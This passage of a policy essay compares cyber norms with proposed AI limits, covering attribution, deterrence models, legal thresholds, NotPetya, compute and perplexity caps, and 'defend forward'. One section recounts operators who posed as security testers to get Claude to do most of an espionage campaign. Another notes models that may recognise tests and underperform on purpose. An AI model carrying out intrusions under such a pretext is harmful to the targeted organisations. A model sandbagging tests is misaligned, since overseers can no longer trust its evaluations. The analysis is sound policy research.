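| Winter Olympics | February 2018 | October 2020 | 32 months |
| Attempt on the British foreign ministry | March 2018 | October 2018 | 7 months |
| Attempt on a British defence laboratory | April 2018 | October 2018 | 6 months |
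| Attacks on Georgian websites | October 2019 | February 2020 | 4 months |

The trend is less steep than it looks. Britain published the list in October 2020, so it leaves out any attack from late 2019 that Britain took more than a year to attribute. Later cases still suggest a real change. The accusation over Viasat, for example, took less than three months.

British analysts were at least 95% confident in their attribution of every operation in the table, including those announced only years later. It is unclear when they reached that confidence in each case. Public attribution took about half a year for the two attempts on British institutions and more than three years for the Ukrainian blackouts, which suggests that the timing depends on the choice to accuse as well as the evidence.

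Governments also choose how much to allege. When the EU complained in July 2021 of hacking from Chinese territory, it did not say whether the hackers worked for the Chinese government. On the same day, the United States and Britain said that the Chinese state had backed the hackers. Joint accusations of this kind have become familiar since about 2018, but they are far from routine, as EuRepoC's European record for 2025 showed.

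The worked model of restraint had a single probability, *a*, that a victim traces a breach to the culprit. It may be better to treat *a* as the probability that the victim identifies the culprit multiplied by the probability that it is then willing to act. A government that identifies the culprit in nine cases out of ten, but is willing to act in only a third of those, has an *a* of 0.3, which is half the value in the weakest row of the earlier table. A government can retaliate quietly without persuading anybody, but it needs proof that others will accept when it wants allies to join in sanctions, or when it accuses a state whose friends distrust its intelligence services.

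### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues model how uncertainty about the culprit affects deterrence. The model has one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of which has a chance to strike at a time. An attacker gains *x* from an attack, an amount only it knows, and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack happened and who was behind it. It gains *y* from retaliating against the guilty party and *y* − 1, which is a loss, from retaliating against an innocent one. The defender therefore retaliates only if the probability that a suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − *y*.

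In this model, attackers affect one another only by changing whom the defender suspects. If North Korea attacks more often, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects everyone else less. The others are then less likely to face retaliation, so they attack more too. Wolitzky told MIT News that a country that always retaliates against Russia and China leaves North Korea and Iran free to attack.

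One of their examples shows how better detection can backfire. Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. In each period, Israel can attack, Saudi Arabia can attack, or neither can, each with a one-third chance. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. It misses a third of all attacks. A detected Israeli attack always looks Israeli, but a detected Saudi attack looks Saudi half the time and Israeli the other half.

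Under these conditions Iran's threats work fairly well. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes half. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, while one that looks Israeli has a 76% chance of being Israeli, just enough for Iran to retaliate.

Now suppose Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they appear to come from Saudi Arabia. An attack that looks Saudi may now be Israeli, so Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate against Saudi Arabia, and Saudi Arabia starts to attack at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that an apparently Israeli attack is Israeli falls below 75% as well, and Iran stops retaliating against either country. Both rivals then attack whenever they can. The chance of an attack in any period rises from 43% to 67%, even though Iran misses fewer attacks than before.

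Baliga and colleagues prove that better detection strengthens deterrence if the defender can identify the newly detected attackers, or if detection improves independently of identification. Fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence. Better detection can weaken it when the defender detects more attacks whose perpetrators are especially hard to tell apart.

Better evidence can backfire too. Suppose American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. When an attack arrives from North Korean servers without that code, the analysts doubt more than before that North Korea is responsible, and the United States retaliates less. In the paper's numerical example, the probability of an attack rises from a quarter to a third.

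Under the model, hackers should also impersonate states that are already aggressive and easy to identify. Olympic Destroyer fits this prediction, since Russia's false flag pointed to North Korea, which had a reputation for destructive hacking. But false flags show only that hackers try to shift suspicion, and nobody has shown that North Korea's record made Russia attack more often. The numbers in the examples are also invented. Finally, the model assumes that a defender who is sure of the culprit will want to retaliate if the benefit is positive, which leaves out much of the reluctance visible in the British dates.

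### An AI company accuses a state

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude models to break into computer networks. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. The operators told the model they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closed the accounts, and warned the affected organisations and the authorities.

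Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, Fortune (2025) reported in November, two months after the discovery. That was quick compared with the British accusations. But Anthropic did not explain why it thought the operators were Chinese or what tied them to the state. It published no internet addresses, code samples or account details, and did not name the victims. After the Olympics, by contrast, Kaspersky identified the exact files it had examined so that other laboratories could repeat the work. The victims in Anthropic's case could perhaps confirm that someone had broken in, and the authorities may have seen more, but everyone else had to trust the company.

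The accusation may well be right. Anthropic could see the accounts and the operators' instructions, which is better evidence than most hacking victims have. It also had reasons to keep details from other hackers, but Beijing and its partners would be unlikely to accept an American company's accusation without proof.

AI could also make some of the usual clues less useful. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools, and a model carried out most of the attack, so their own habits probably left fewer traces. Anthropic warns that less experienced groups may now be able to mount operations on this scale. If so, a sophisticated attack is weaker evidence that a state was responsible, and investigators have more suspects to consider. An AI provider's records can replace some of the lost clues, but not if the hackers run a downloaded model on their own machines.

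### Who is behind a training run

A large training run is easier to attribute than a hack, at least once somebody has noticed it. The data centre has an address in a particular country, an owner, and a power company that bills a customer. Hackers can hide where they are by routing an attack through somewhere like Abu Dhabi, which isn't possible with a data centre. Framing a rival would also be difficult, because a forger can't plant 32,000 chips in another country as easily as they can copy a Rich header. And if only two or three states have the chips for a forbidden run, there are few suspects.

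A developer can make this harder by splitting the run among, say, seven smaller sites owned by different companies in different countries. Each owner could truthfully say that its share was below the limit. To show a breach, a verifier would have to prove that all seven sites were training the same model and then establish who was coordinating them.

When chips are rented, their owner and their user are different parties. Suppose a developer runs a job from one country on chips in a second, rented through a subsidiary in a third. The cloud company knows which account paid but may not know who is behind it. Monitoring the chips would show that a large run took place, but not which government should be held responsible.

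Even where the developer is known, its government can say a private company acted alone. Under the effective control test, the accuser would have to show that officials controlled that particular run, which could be as hard as proving state control of a hacking group's operation. Norway's due diligence standard would fit AI better than hacking, because a government can hardly claim it could not have known about a site drawing 45 megawatts. But states that reject due diligence as binding law for cyberspace may not accept it for AI either.

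Negotiators could avoid the problem by writing responsibility into the agreement. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and supervise. An AI agreement could likewise make governments answerable for every large training run on their territory or by their companies abroad. The accuser would then need to prove only where the run took place or which company was behind it. The rule would also cover most rented chips if it bound both the host country and the developer's home country. It would give governments a strong reason to watch their own companies, which some of them may resent.

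Such a rule would not help much with a finished model of uncertain origin. If inspectors find a state using a model above the agreed limit, the state may have trained it in secret, stolen it, bought it from a thief, or adapted one that somebody else released. A state that trained the model in secret could claim any of the other origins, and its possession of the model would not disprove the claim. Similarly, the presence of Mimikatz in Olympic Destroyer did not show who had written the rest of the malware. To prove who trained the model, investigators would have to connect it to particular chips, records or people. An agreement could also ban the use of such a model, whoever trained it. Investigators would then only have to show who was running it.

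## Thresholds: deciding what counts as a breach

A government that has detected a cyber operation and identified the culprit still has to show that the operation broke a rule. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had copied files on about 22 million people, many with security clearances, from the government's personnel office. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect, but said one had to salute the Chinese and that American spies would not have hesitated given the same opportunity. The worked model's *t*, the probability that a victim treats an act as a breach, was therefore close to zero, even though the United States had detected the theft and had a leading suspect.

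### The legal ladder

No treaty deals specifically with hacking by states, so governments apply older rules of international law. These rules set out levels of breach based on how severe an operation's effects are, and the victim may do more in response at each higher level. The Norwegian government gives examples for most of the levels.

| Rung | Test | Norwegian example | Strongest lawful response |
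|---|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | Belongs to the gravest uses of force | Causing an aircraft to crash | Force in self-defence |
| Use of force | Has effects comparable to those of conventional weapons | Destroying stocks of vaccines | Countermeasures without force |
| Forbidden intervention | Coerces a state in matters it is free to decide, such as foreign policy | Cutting off electricity for a time to force a change of policy | Countermeasures without force |
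| Violation of sovereignty | Damages or disables systems on another state's territory, or interferes with the work of its government | Cutting off police cars from their dispatchers | Countermeasures without force |
| Spying | Copies information and does nothing else | None, since Norway does not consider it illegal in itself | Unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats |

If one state acts unlawfully against another, the victim may take countermeasures to make it stop. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as disabling the offending state's servers. Spying alone does not give the victim this right, because no general rule bans it, though a spy may break other rules in the process. The Tallinn Manual, an unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes the view that an agent who enters a country and plugs in a USB stick carrying malicious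 code violates its sovereignty. Its experts disagreed on whether stealing the same files from abroad would do so.

The categories of breach also overlap. Norway gives a fire at a petrochemical plant as an example of violated sovereignty, but says elsewhere that physical damage could clearly amount to a use of force. It accepts that international law has not settled the exact threshold for violating sovereignty. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, which removes the distinction between a use of force and an armed attack.

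The sharpest disagreement is over sovereignty. In May 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules but does not itself forbid any cyber operation. In the British view, an operation that falls short of forbidden intervention breaks no general rule of sovereignty. France took nearly the opposite view in 2019, saying that a state which enters French systems without permission, or produces effects on French territory by digital means, may at the least be violating French sovereignty.

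Suppose a foreign agency disables a furniture maker's computers for two days and demands nothing. France could call this a violation of its sovereignty. Norway would first consider the intrusion's scale and consequences. Britain would probably conclude that no rule had been broken, because nobody tried to coerce it. The British government has narrowed this gap in the rules by reading the ban on intervention broadly. In 2022 it said the ban could cover disruption of energy supplies, essential medical care, elections or the stability of the economy.

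Only 37 states, about a fifth of the UN's members, had published their own position on international law in cyberspace by October 2026, according to Khotcholava's UNIDIR article *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026). The African Union and the European Union have each issued a joint position, so more states than that have some view on record. The African Union's position is even stricter than France's, since it treats any unauthorised access by a foreign state as unlawful, however little harm it does.

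### The critical-infrastructure norm, phrase by phrase

This dispute matters for the voluntary norms because norm 13(f), on critical infrastructure, refers to international law. An accused state can argue about nearly every phrase in the norm.

| Phrase in 13(f) | What an accused state can say |
|---|---|
| "should not" | This is a recommendation, so ignoring it is not unlawful |
| "conduct or knowingly support" | The hackers live here, but we did not help them or know their plans |
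| "contrary to its obligations under international law" | No binding rule forbade this operation |
| "intentionally damages" | The program spread further than anyone intended |
| "critical infrastructure" | The target was not critical, or nobody had told us that it was |
| "to provide services to the public" | We hit an office network, and the public service continued |

The reference to international law probably provides the most useful excuse. A government that shares the British view of sovereignty can admit to a disruptive operation and still deny that it broke the norm. In wartime, it can also argue that a power grid was a lawful target because it supplied the enemy's army.

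The norm covers activity that "intentionally damages" infrastructure "or otherwise impairs" its use, but the grammar leaves it unclear whether the impairment must also be intentional. A state is answerable for the side effects of its operations if intent isn't required, but if it is, a careless attacker has a better defence than a careful one.

Countries define critical infrastructure differently. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study by the European think tank Interface, points out that German law designates only some hospitals as critical for cybersecurity. Taken literally, the norm against attacking critical infrastructure would allow an attack on a smaller hospital, even if patients died. Many governments also keep their lists secret, which may be sensible for defence but lets an attacker claim ignorance.

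An accuser has to win the argument on each of the last five phrases. If it had an independent 90% chance on each, it would win all five only 59% of the time. Although no single phrase is especially weak, that is not far above the 0.5 for *t* in the weakest row of the worked model.

Interface proposes more precise wording, with seven warning signs that an operation has become irresponsible. They include physical injury, interference in elections, and access to civilian infrastructure kept for later disruption. The sign about infrastructure would cover Volt Typhoon, which 13(f) arguably does not, but defenders would still have to tell whether an intruder was keeping access for disruption or for spying.

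### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, hackers working for Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program that many companies used for their taxes. NotPetya scrambled a computer's files and displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files. It spread on its own, using the stolen EternalBlue exploit and passwords it found on infected machines, so one infected computer in an office in Ukraine could disable a multinational company's whole network. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers.

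Few cyberattacks have been as easy to notice as this one. It infected machines at no fewer than 2,000 organisations in more than 60 countries, including Russia, and caused more than $10 billion in damage (Fei, 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms*).

Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya cyberattack on 15 February 2018, and other governments joined them. The White House called the attack reckless and indiscriminate. The British statement accused Russia of "a continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty". Neither government said which rule of international law Russia had broken. Three months later, Jeremy Wright, the British Attorney General, gave the speech denying that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations, so the British accusation was apparently a political one rather than a legal one.

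NotPetya is hard to classify under these legal thresholds. It did not cause physical destruction comparable to a bomb's, so it would have been hard to call it an armed attack. By Norway's later standard, its widespread economic effects could have made it a use of force. It probably was not a forbidden intervention against Denmark, since nobody was trying to make Denmark do anything. A violation of sovereignty fits best, because the program disabled so many systems, but Britain had no such rule to invoke. Because there was an armed conflict in eastern Ukraine, Russia may also have broken the ban on indiscriminate attacks in war, but governments dispute whether destroying data legally counts as an attack.

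Norm 13(f) also applies more clearly to some of the damage than to the rest. The damage to Ukrainian banks and public services was presumably deliberate, but the damage to Maersk was probably a side effect. Russia could have defended the latter by citing the norm's word "intentionally" if it had not denied everything.

Judges have had to decide what kind of act NotPetya was, but only in an insurance dispute. The American drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for its losses, and its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded warlike acts. New Jersey courts sided with Merck in 2022 and 2023, but they were interpreting a commercial contract, so their rulings do not settle which rule Russia broke.

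### Why governments leave the lines vague

Efrony and Shany found the same reluctance among both attackers and victims in the operations they studied. They compared the rules in the Tallinn Manual with what states did and said, and concluded that it was unclear whether states accepted the rules and that governments differed in how much they wanted legal certainty.

A government that also hacks has good reasons to avoid saying whether an operation was unlawful. If it declares one unlawful, its rivals can cite that declaration against its own operations. After Stuxnet, American officials would find it awkward to call every attack on industrial machinery a use of force. Accusing another state of an armed attack also puts the victim under pressure to respond accordingly, which it may not want to do. This silence leaves the law underdeveloped, because customary international law develops partly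 from what governments say they are obliged to do.

The African Union's strict position fits this explanation, since it comes mostly from states with little to lose from a ban. France is an exception, because it has its own offensive cyber forces and still chose a strict reading of sovereignty. Perhaps it wants the right to accuse others more than it fears being accused, or expects its own operations to remain secret.

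Another, more respectable argument for vague thresholds is that attackers who don't know exactly where the line is may stay further away from it instead of going right up to it. Since 2014, NATO has said that it would decide case by case whether a cyberattack calls for collective defence, and it has avoided naming a level of damage that would qualify.

A small example shows when a vague threshold deters more than a clear one. Suppose an attacker gains one unit for each step of damage on a ten-step scale and would lose eight units if the victim responded. If the victim has announced that it will respond to anything above step five, the attacker stops at five. Now suppose the attacker knows only that the threshold lies between three and seven, with every point equally likely. Each step beyond three gains it one unit but adds 25 percentage points to the chance of losing eight, an expected loss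 of two, so the attacker stops at three.

This depends on the victim being likely to respond once an attack crosses the line. If the victim responds only 40% of the time, the attacker's average penalty for crossing is 3.2, and the attacker does best by going all the way to ten. A clear line would also fail at that response rate. But a vague line makes a low rate more likely, because a victim that never said where the line was can decide afterwards that nobody crossed it.

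The low severity of operations between rivals up to 2020 fits this reasoning, since military retaliation for an armed attack is believable, but it fits Herrmann's explanation equally well. Governments seldom respond to less severe breaches, so attackers have little to fear from uncertainty about where the lower thresholds lie.

### Compute lines

Limits on AI development can use numbers instead. Lawmakers have already used training compute to set the threshold above which extra duties apply.

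| Law | Line | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The developer must publish information about the model and report serious safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
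| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Large developers must have safety plans and report incidents |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of these laws requires a developer to stop when it crosses the threshold. They are evidence that legislators can agree on an exact number when crossing it brings paperwork, but weaker evidence that rival governments could agree on one when crossing it would halt a project.

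These thresholds are clearer than norm 13(f), but developers can still argue about which computation counts. Under the EU law, the total includes computation used to produce artificial training data. California's definition mentions later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is further training that rewards a model for good answers, but it does not mention artificial data. A company that used an older model to write training data for a new one might therefore get different totals under the two laws.

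Developers can calculate how many operations a model used from their own records, but outsiders have to estimate. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed American threshold of 10^25 operations as about 100 times too low, saying leading models used roughly 10^27. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he worried the rule would burden small developers. Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates had usually been too high.

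Sacks and Kaplan could both be right, because "most" allows for a few much larger models. Even so, some of the year's leading models apparently fell outside California's definition of a frontier model. The pseudonymous forum writer backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) noted that the figures include reinforcement learning and called them bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. This is a fair worry about a fixed threshold of 10^26. It matters less for an agreement with a lower threshold, though that would cover many more data centres.

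Compute thresholds also go out of date fastest. Training efficiency is estimated to improve sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that now requires a training run at California's threshold would, about fifteen months from now, require only a run at the EU's, which is ten times lower. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, and California's technology department must recommend updates each year. But two rival states would have to renegotiate theirs, and whichever benefited from the old threshold could refuse.

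Lawmakers also can't be sure that a line drawn today will cover the dangers that matter later. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting leaves the risks in place. California's SB 53 had been in effect for less than a year when Pho reported, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (September 2026), that the law did not cover a hack by an OpenAI system.

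### Capability lines

A threshold can also be defined by what a model can do, such as break into a well-defended network or carry out a month of AI research without help. These abilities are closer to what people fear than the number of operations used to train the model. A ban on models that can design a new virus would not need updating when training became cheaper.

One successful test proves that a model has a given ability, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. The testers may have written poor instructions, denied the model a useful tool or given it too little time. The model may also recognise the test and underperform on purpose. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as expecting models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them. If a developer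 accused of crossing a capability threshold offered a failed test in its defence, nobody could therefore fully trust the result.

Tests also have a limited range. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what it could measure without new tasks. That result would have shown a breach of a ten-hour limit, but the test could not have determined whether the model exceeded a forty-hour one. In another test, which asks AI systems to reproduce published research results, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Tests may therefore need replacing even if an agreement continues to restrict the same ability.

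An index that combines many tests has a wider range, but it is too imprecise for close cases. The frontier on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147, with a likely range from 145.3 to 148.5. That range covers almost three months of progress at the frontier, about as long as a company might need to train its next model, and two honest laboratories could disagree for that long about whether a model had crossed the line.

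The most relevant evidence may also be private. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR was able to ask the company more than two dozen questions about it. A rival government would want at least as much access before accepting that a model was below the threshold, and the company would probably refuse.

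### Lines based on prediction quality

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that might avoid some of these problems. It concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the model's loss on it is −ln *p*. The pretraining loss is the average over a large text that the model has not seen before, and perplexity is that loss turned back into a number of choices:

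perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's abilities come from its skill at prediction, so log-perplexity, which measures that skill, tracks general progress better than a collection of separate tests. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores and suggested that developers agree on "common limits" that none would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as expecting new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If those figures are natural logarithms per token, the model's uncertainty would be about the same as in a choice between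 two equally likely tokens.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would loosen as safety methods improved. But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

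Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit does not become obsolete when a company finds a more efficient way to pretrain its models, because the company then reaches the limit sooner. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. But companies need a common standard before they can compare their results. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, which lowers the measured perplexity.

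Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their average losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63. Only the second model falls below a limit of 0.69, and so breaches it, though it predicts the text no better than the first. Companies could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and by using the same hidden text for every model. Someone would have to choose that text, keep it secret, and get access to each company's unreleased models.

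Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December and published the company's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that companies could also use the time below the cap to find better training methods.

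OpenAI's history supports the objection. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 to limit pretraining loss to a level slightly beyond GPT-4's, the limit would have allowed most of the progress of those years.

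In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how quickly such a cap on perplexity would lose its effect. Open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same holds elsewhere, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly to the leading companies, especially under a cap, when they would put all their effort into other methods, so the true slowdown could be smaller.

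Both companies have a stake in this argument. A limit per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to it than OpenAI's, and a limit on pretraining would favour whichever company was better at the later stages. Kaplan's objections are still strong, since the main evidence for them comes from OpenAI's models.

### How AI's difficulty differs

Governments could write clearer cyber norms. They could promise, for example, to keep out of the control systems of foreign power grids, without leaving each state to decide what is critical or which laws apply. They have had more than ten years to do so, and the states with the most advanced hacking units have shown little interest. The vagueness of the existing norms therefore seems mostly deliberate, though some of it was needed to get agreement from states that disagree about the law.

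Companies and legislators are already offering exact numerical thresholds for AI, but these stop matching the danger over time. In the worked model, a vague threshold lowers *t*, because the victim can't be sure that an act was a breach. An exact threshold can keep *t* high, but as it ages, developers can do increasingly dangerous things without crossing it, so *c*, the benefit of mutual restraint, falls instead. Better inspectors would not help, since they would correctly report that everyone was complying.

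AI agreements could still become vague in the way cyber norms are. The United States and China have not defined "serious incidents" in their AI channel. OpenAI's proposal uses an exact measure for its limit, but a company may pass the limit once it has shown adequate safeguards, which is a much less exact condition. A developer that wanted to continue could argue about the word "adequate" much as states argue about "critical infrastructure". Nobody has tested whether governments would accept an exact numerical limit that stopped their own most valuable programme.

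The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad rule with an exact list. It bans making or keeping any toxic chemical as a weapon, and it separately lists particular chemicals for inspectors to watch. In 2018, attackers whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The general ban already covered Novichok agents, although the list did not include them until the convention's members added them the following year. An AI agreement could similarly ban the training of AI systems that people cannot monitor, and add a compute limit that falls every year unless the parties vote to change it. The falling limit would account for predictable efficiency gains. Only the broad rule would cover an unexpected breakthrough, and to apply it the parties would have to agree on what it means to monitor a system.

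## Constant small breaches and weak punishment

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling described a child told by a parent to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and puts its feet in. When nobody objects, it stands up, then wades in the shallows, and before long it is swimming. Each step is only slightly worse than the last, so the parent never finds a good moment to intervene. States use this approach, which strategists call salami tactics, to get around one another's threats.

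Constant hacking may justify a serious response even when no single intrusion does. Suppose a rival's intrusions do a country one unit of harm a month, and a serious response, such as broad trade sanctions, would do it ten. If the country gives each month's harm 95% of the weight of the month before, all future intrusions add up to 19 units, so a response that was certain to end them would prevent almost twice as much harm as it caused. The response is worthwhile as long as its chance of ending them is above about 53%. If the chance were only 4%, it would prevent 0.76 units of harm on average, and the government would do better to put up with the intrusions.

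Hacking appears to work poorly as a means of pressure. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, examined 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 11, or 4%, seem to have won even a temporary political concession, and in each case the attacker was also using other kinds of pressure. If hacking back works no better, governments are right to doubt that it would stop the next intrusion.

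Tolerance then changes what everyone expects. Customary international law grows out of what states do and accept, so a government that has put up with a practice for ten years will struggle to call it a breach later. By then it may also have its own hacking units and not want to give them up.

### Cyber persistence theory

In their 2022 book *Cyber Persistence Theory*, the American scholars Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that this pattern is inherent to cyberspace, and that calls for states to show restraint rest on a misunderstanding of it. Harknett had already made the core argument in a 2017 C4ISRNET interview, *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm*. He said that deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, but that activity in cyberspace is constant.

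Networks connect rival states all the time, which the book calls constant contact. Every state depends on flawed software, and the flaws change as companies update their products. A state that finds a flaw first can copy files, steal money or plant a backdoor before its rival knows about the attempt. An article in War on the Rocks compares this to the *fait accompli*, in which a state takes what it wants and leaves the other side to decide whether reversing it is worth the trouble. A threat to retaliate does little good against gains that are small and already complete, but the gains add up. *Letter to the Editor* (Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett, 2023) gives the example of North Korea, whose hackers have helped to pay for its missile and nuclear programmes.

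On this view, a state becomes secure by keeping the initiative. It looks for its own weaknesses before others find them, enters its rivals' networks to learn their methods, and disrupts their operations early, instead of holding back in the hope that others will too. An essay in The Cipher Brief criticizes American policy before 2018 for relying on that hope.

The theory predicts some restraint. Fischerkeller and colleagues accept that threats may still deter cyber operations as harmful as an armed attack. Below that level, they expect rivals to learn each other's limits by testing them, and to settle into an "agreed competition" that neither side has to write down.

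The theory fits the record of constant, mostly mild operations between rivals. Herrmann's simpler explanation, that governments stick to low-level hacking because that is what hacking is good for, fits equally well. A reviewer for War on the Rocks admired the book's analysis of the environment but thought its policy advice was weaker. Goldman works for US Cyber Command, whose approach the theory supports.

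### Defend forward and its critics

Cyber Command took up that approach before the book came out. The Department of Defense (2018) announced in its cyber strategy that American forces would "defend forward" to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", even when the activity fell below the level of armed conflict. In August 2018, President Trump let the military start offensive operations with much less consultation between agencies than President Obama had required.

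A few of the resulting operations are public. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, Cyber Command cut the internet access of a Russian company that spread propaganda online, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Before the 2020 election, it disrupted Trickbot, then the world's largest network of hijacked computers. It has also sent teams to Montenegro and Ukraine to look for intruders in networks there. The Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* refers to a "significant number" of operations since 2018.

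In its March 2026 strategy, the White House (2026) went further and promised incentives for private companies to disrupt adversaries' networks. In RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful* (2026), James Lewis calls the strategy's emphasis on striking first a major departure, while Erica Lonergan sees a continuation of the policy since 2018.

The 2018 strategy also promised to reinforce the UN norms, including the one on critical infrastructure. Critics doubt that a state can do both. To disable a hijacked network, Cyber Command may have to break into other people's machines in countries that haven't given permission. That could be unlawful under the French or African Union reading of sovereignty, and other governments can copy the practice. The cybersecurity researcher Herb Lin asked what would happen to norms if other cyber powers adopted the American approach, a question that Lawfare's *Initiative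 Persistence and the Consequence for Cyber Norms* tries to answer.

Escalation is also a danger. Lyu Jinghua, in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), wanted the United States to explain which attacks would trigger a forward defence. The Atlantic Council's *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy* (2022) warns that adversaries under pressure may become more reckless, or release tools before testing them properly.

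Fischerkeller (2022), in *A Cyber Persistence Way to Norms*, replies that such operations could support norms better than diplomacy has. In Fischerkeller's view, neither of the two UN norms on restraint addresses what states do in peacetime. More useful norms would protect election systems and ban hijacking ordinary people's devices or tampering with software before it reaches customers. A state could enforce them by quietly disrupting violators, who could then back down without public humiliation.

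Fischerkeller's claim that states had attacked critical infrastructure only in armed conflict no longer holds. Russian-linked hackers have since opened the valve of a Norwegian dam, and Sandworm has apparently tried to disrupt power sites in Poland, though neither country was at war. The examples of enforcement are also discouraging. Trickbot's operators rebuilt their control system within two months. Police disrupted another network, Dridex, in 2015, but it was running again in less than 48 hours, although at a much lower capacity. Fischerkeller concludes that the campaigns have to be continuous.

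*Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) criticizes the theory of persistent engagement for always recommending more of the same. Healey and Snyder find no obvious fall in hostile activity after eight years of the policy. They also doubt that rivals can learn each other's limits through constant contact when their goals are incompatible. Russia's government feels safer when the West is unstable, China's wants foreign technology and the ability to threaten American infrastructure, and the United States doesn't want to give up its own advantages. Each government regards its own moves as acceptable and its rivals' as treachery. For example, American intelligence agencies judged that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he believed the United States was behind the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal.

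Attacks might have risen even faster without defend forward, just as they might have without the UN norms. But defend forward's supporters promised stability. Healey was already asking in 2018 what result would count as failure, and the supporters still have no clear answer.

James Van de Velde would rather abandon cyber norms than give up cyber operations. His Cipher Brief article, *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests*, argues that a pledge to leave infrastructure alone would bind a law-abiding United States but not Russia, which can cheat in secret. The United States might not even complain about a breach it had found, because doing so could reveal its detection methods.

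### Salt Typhoon

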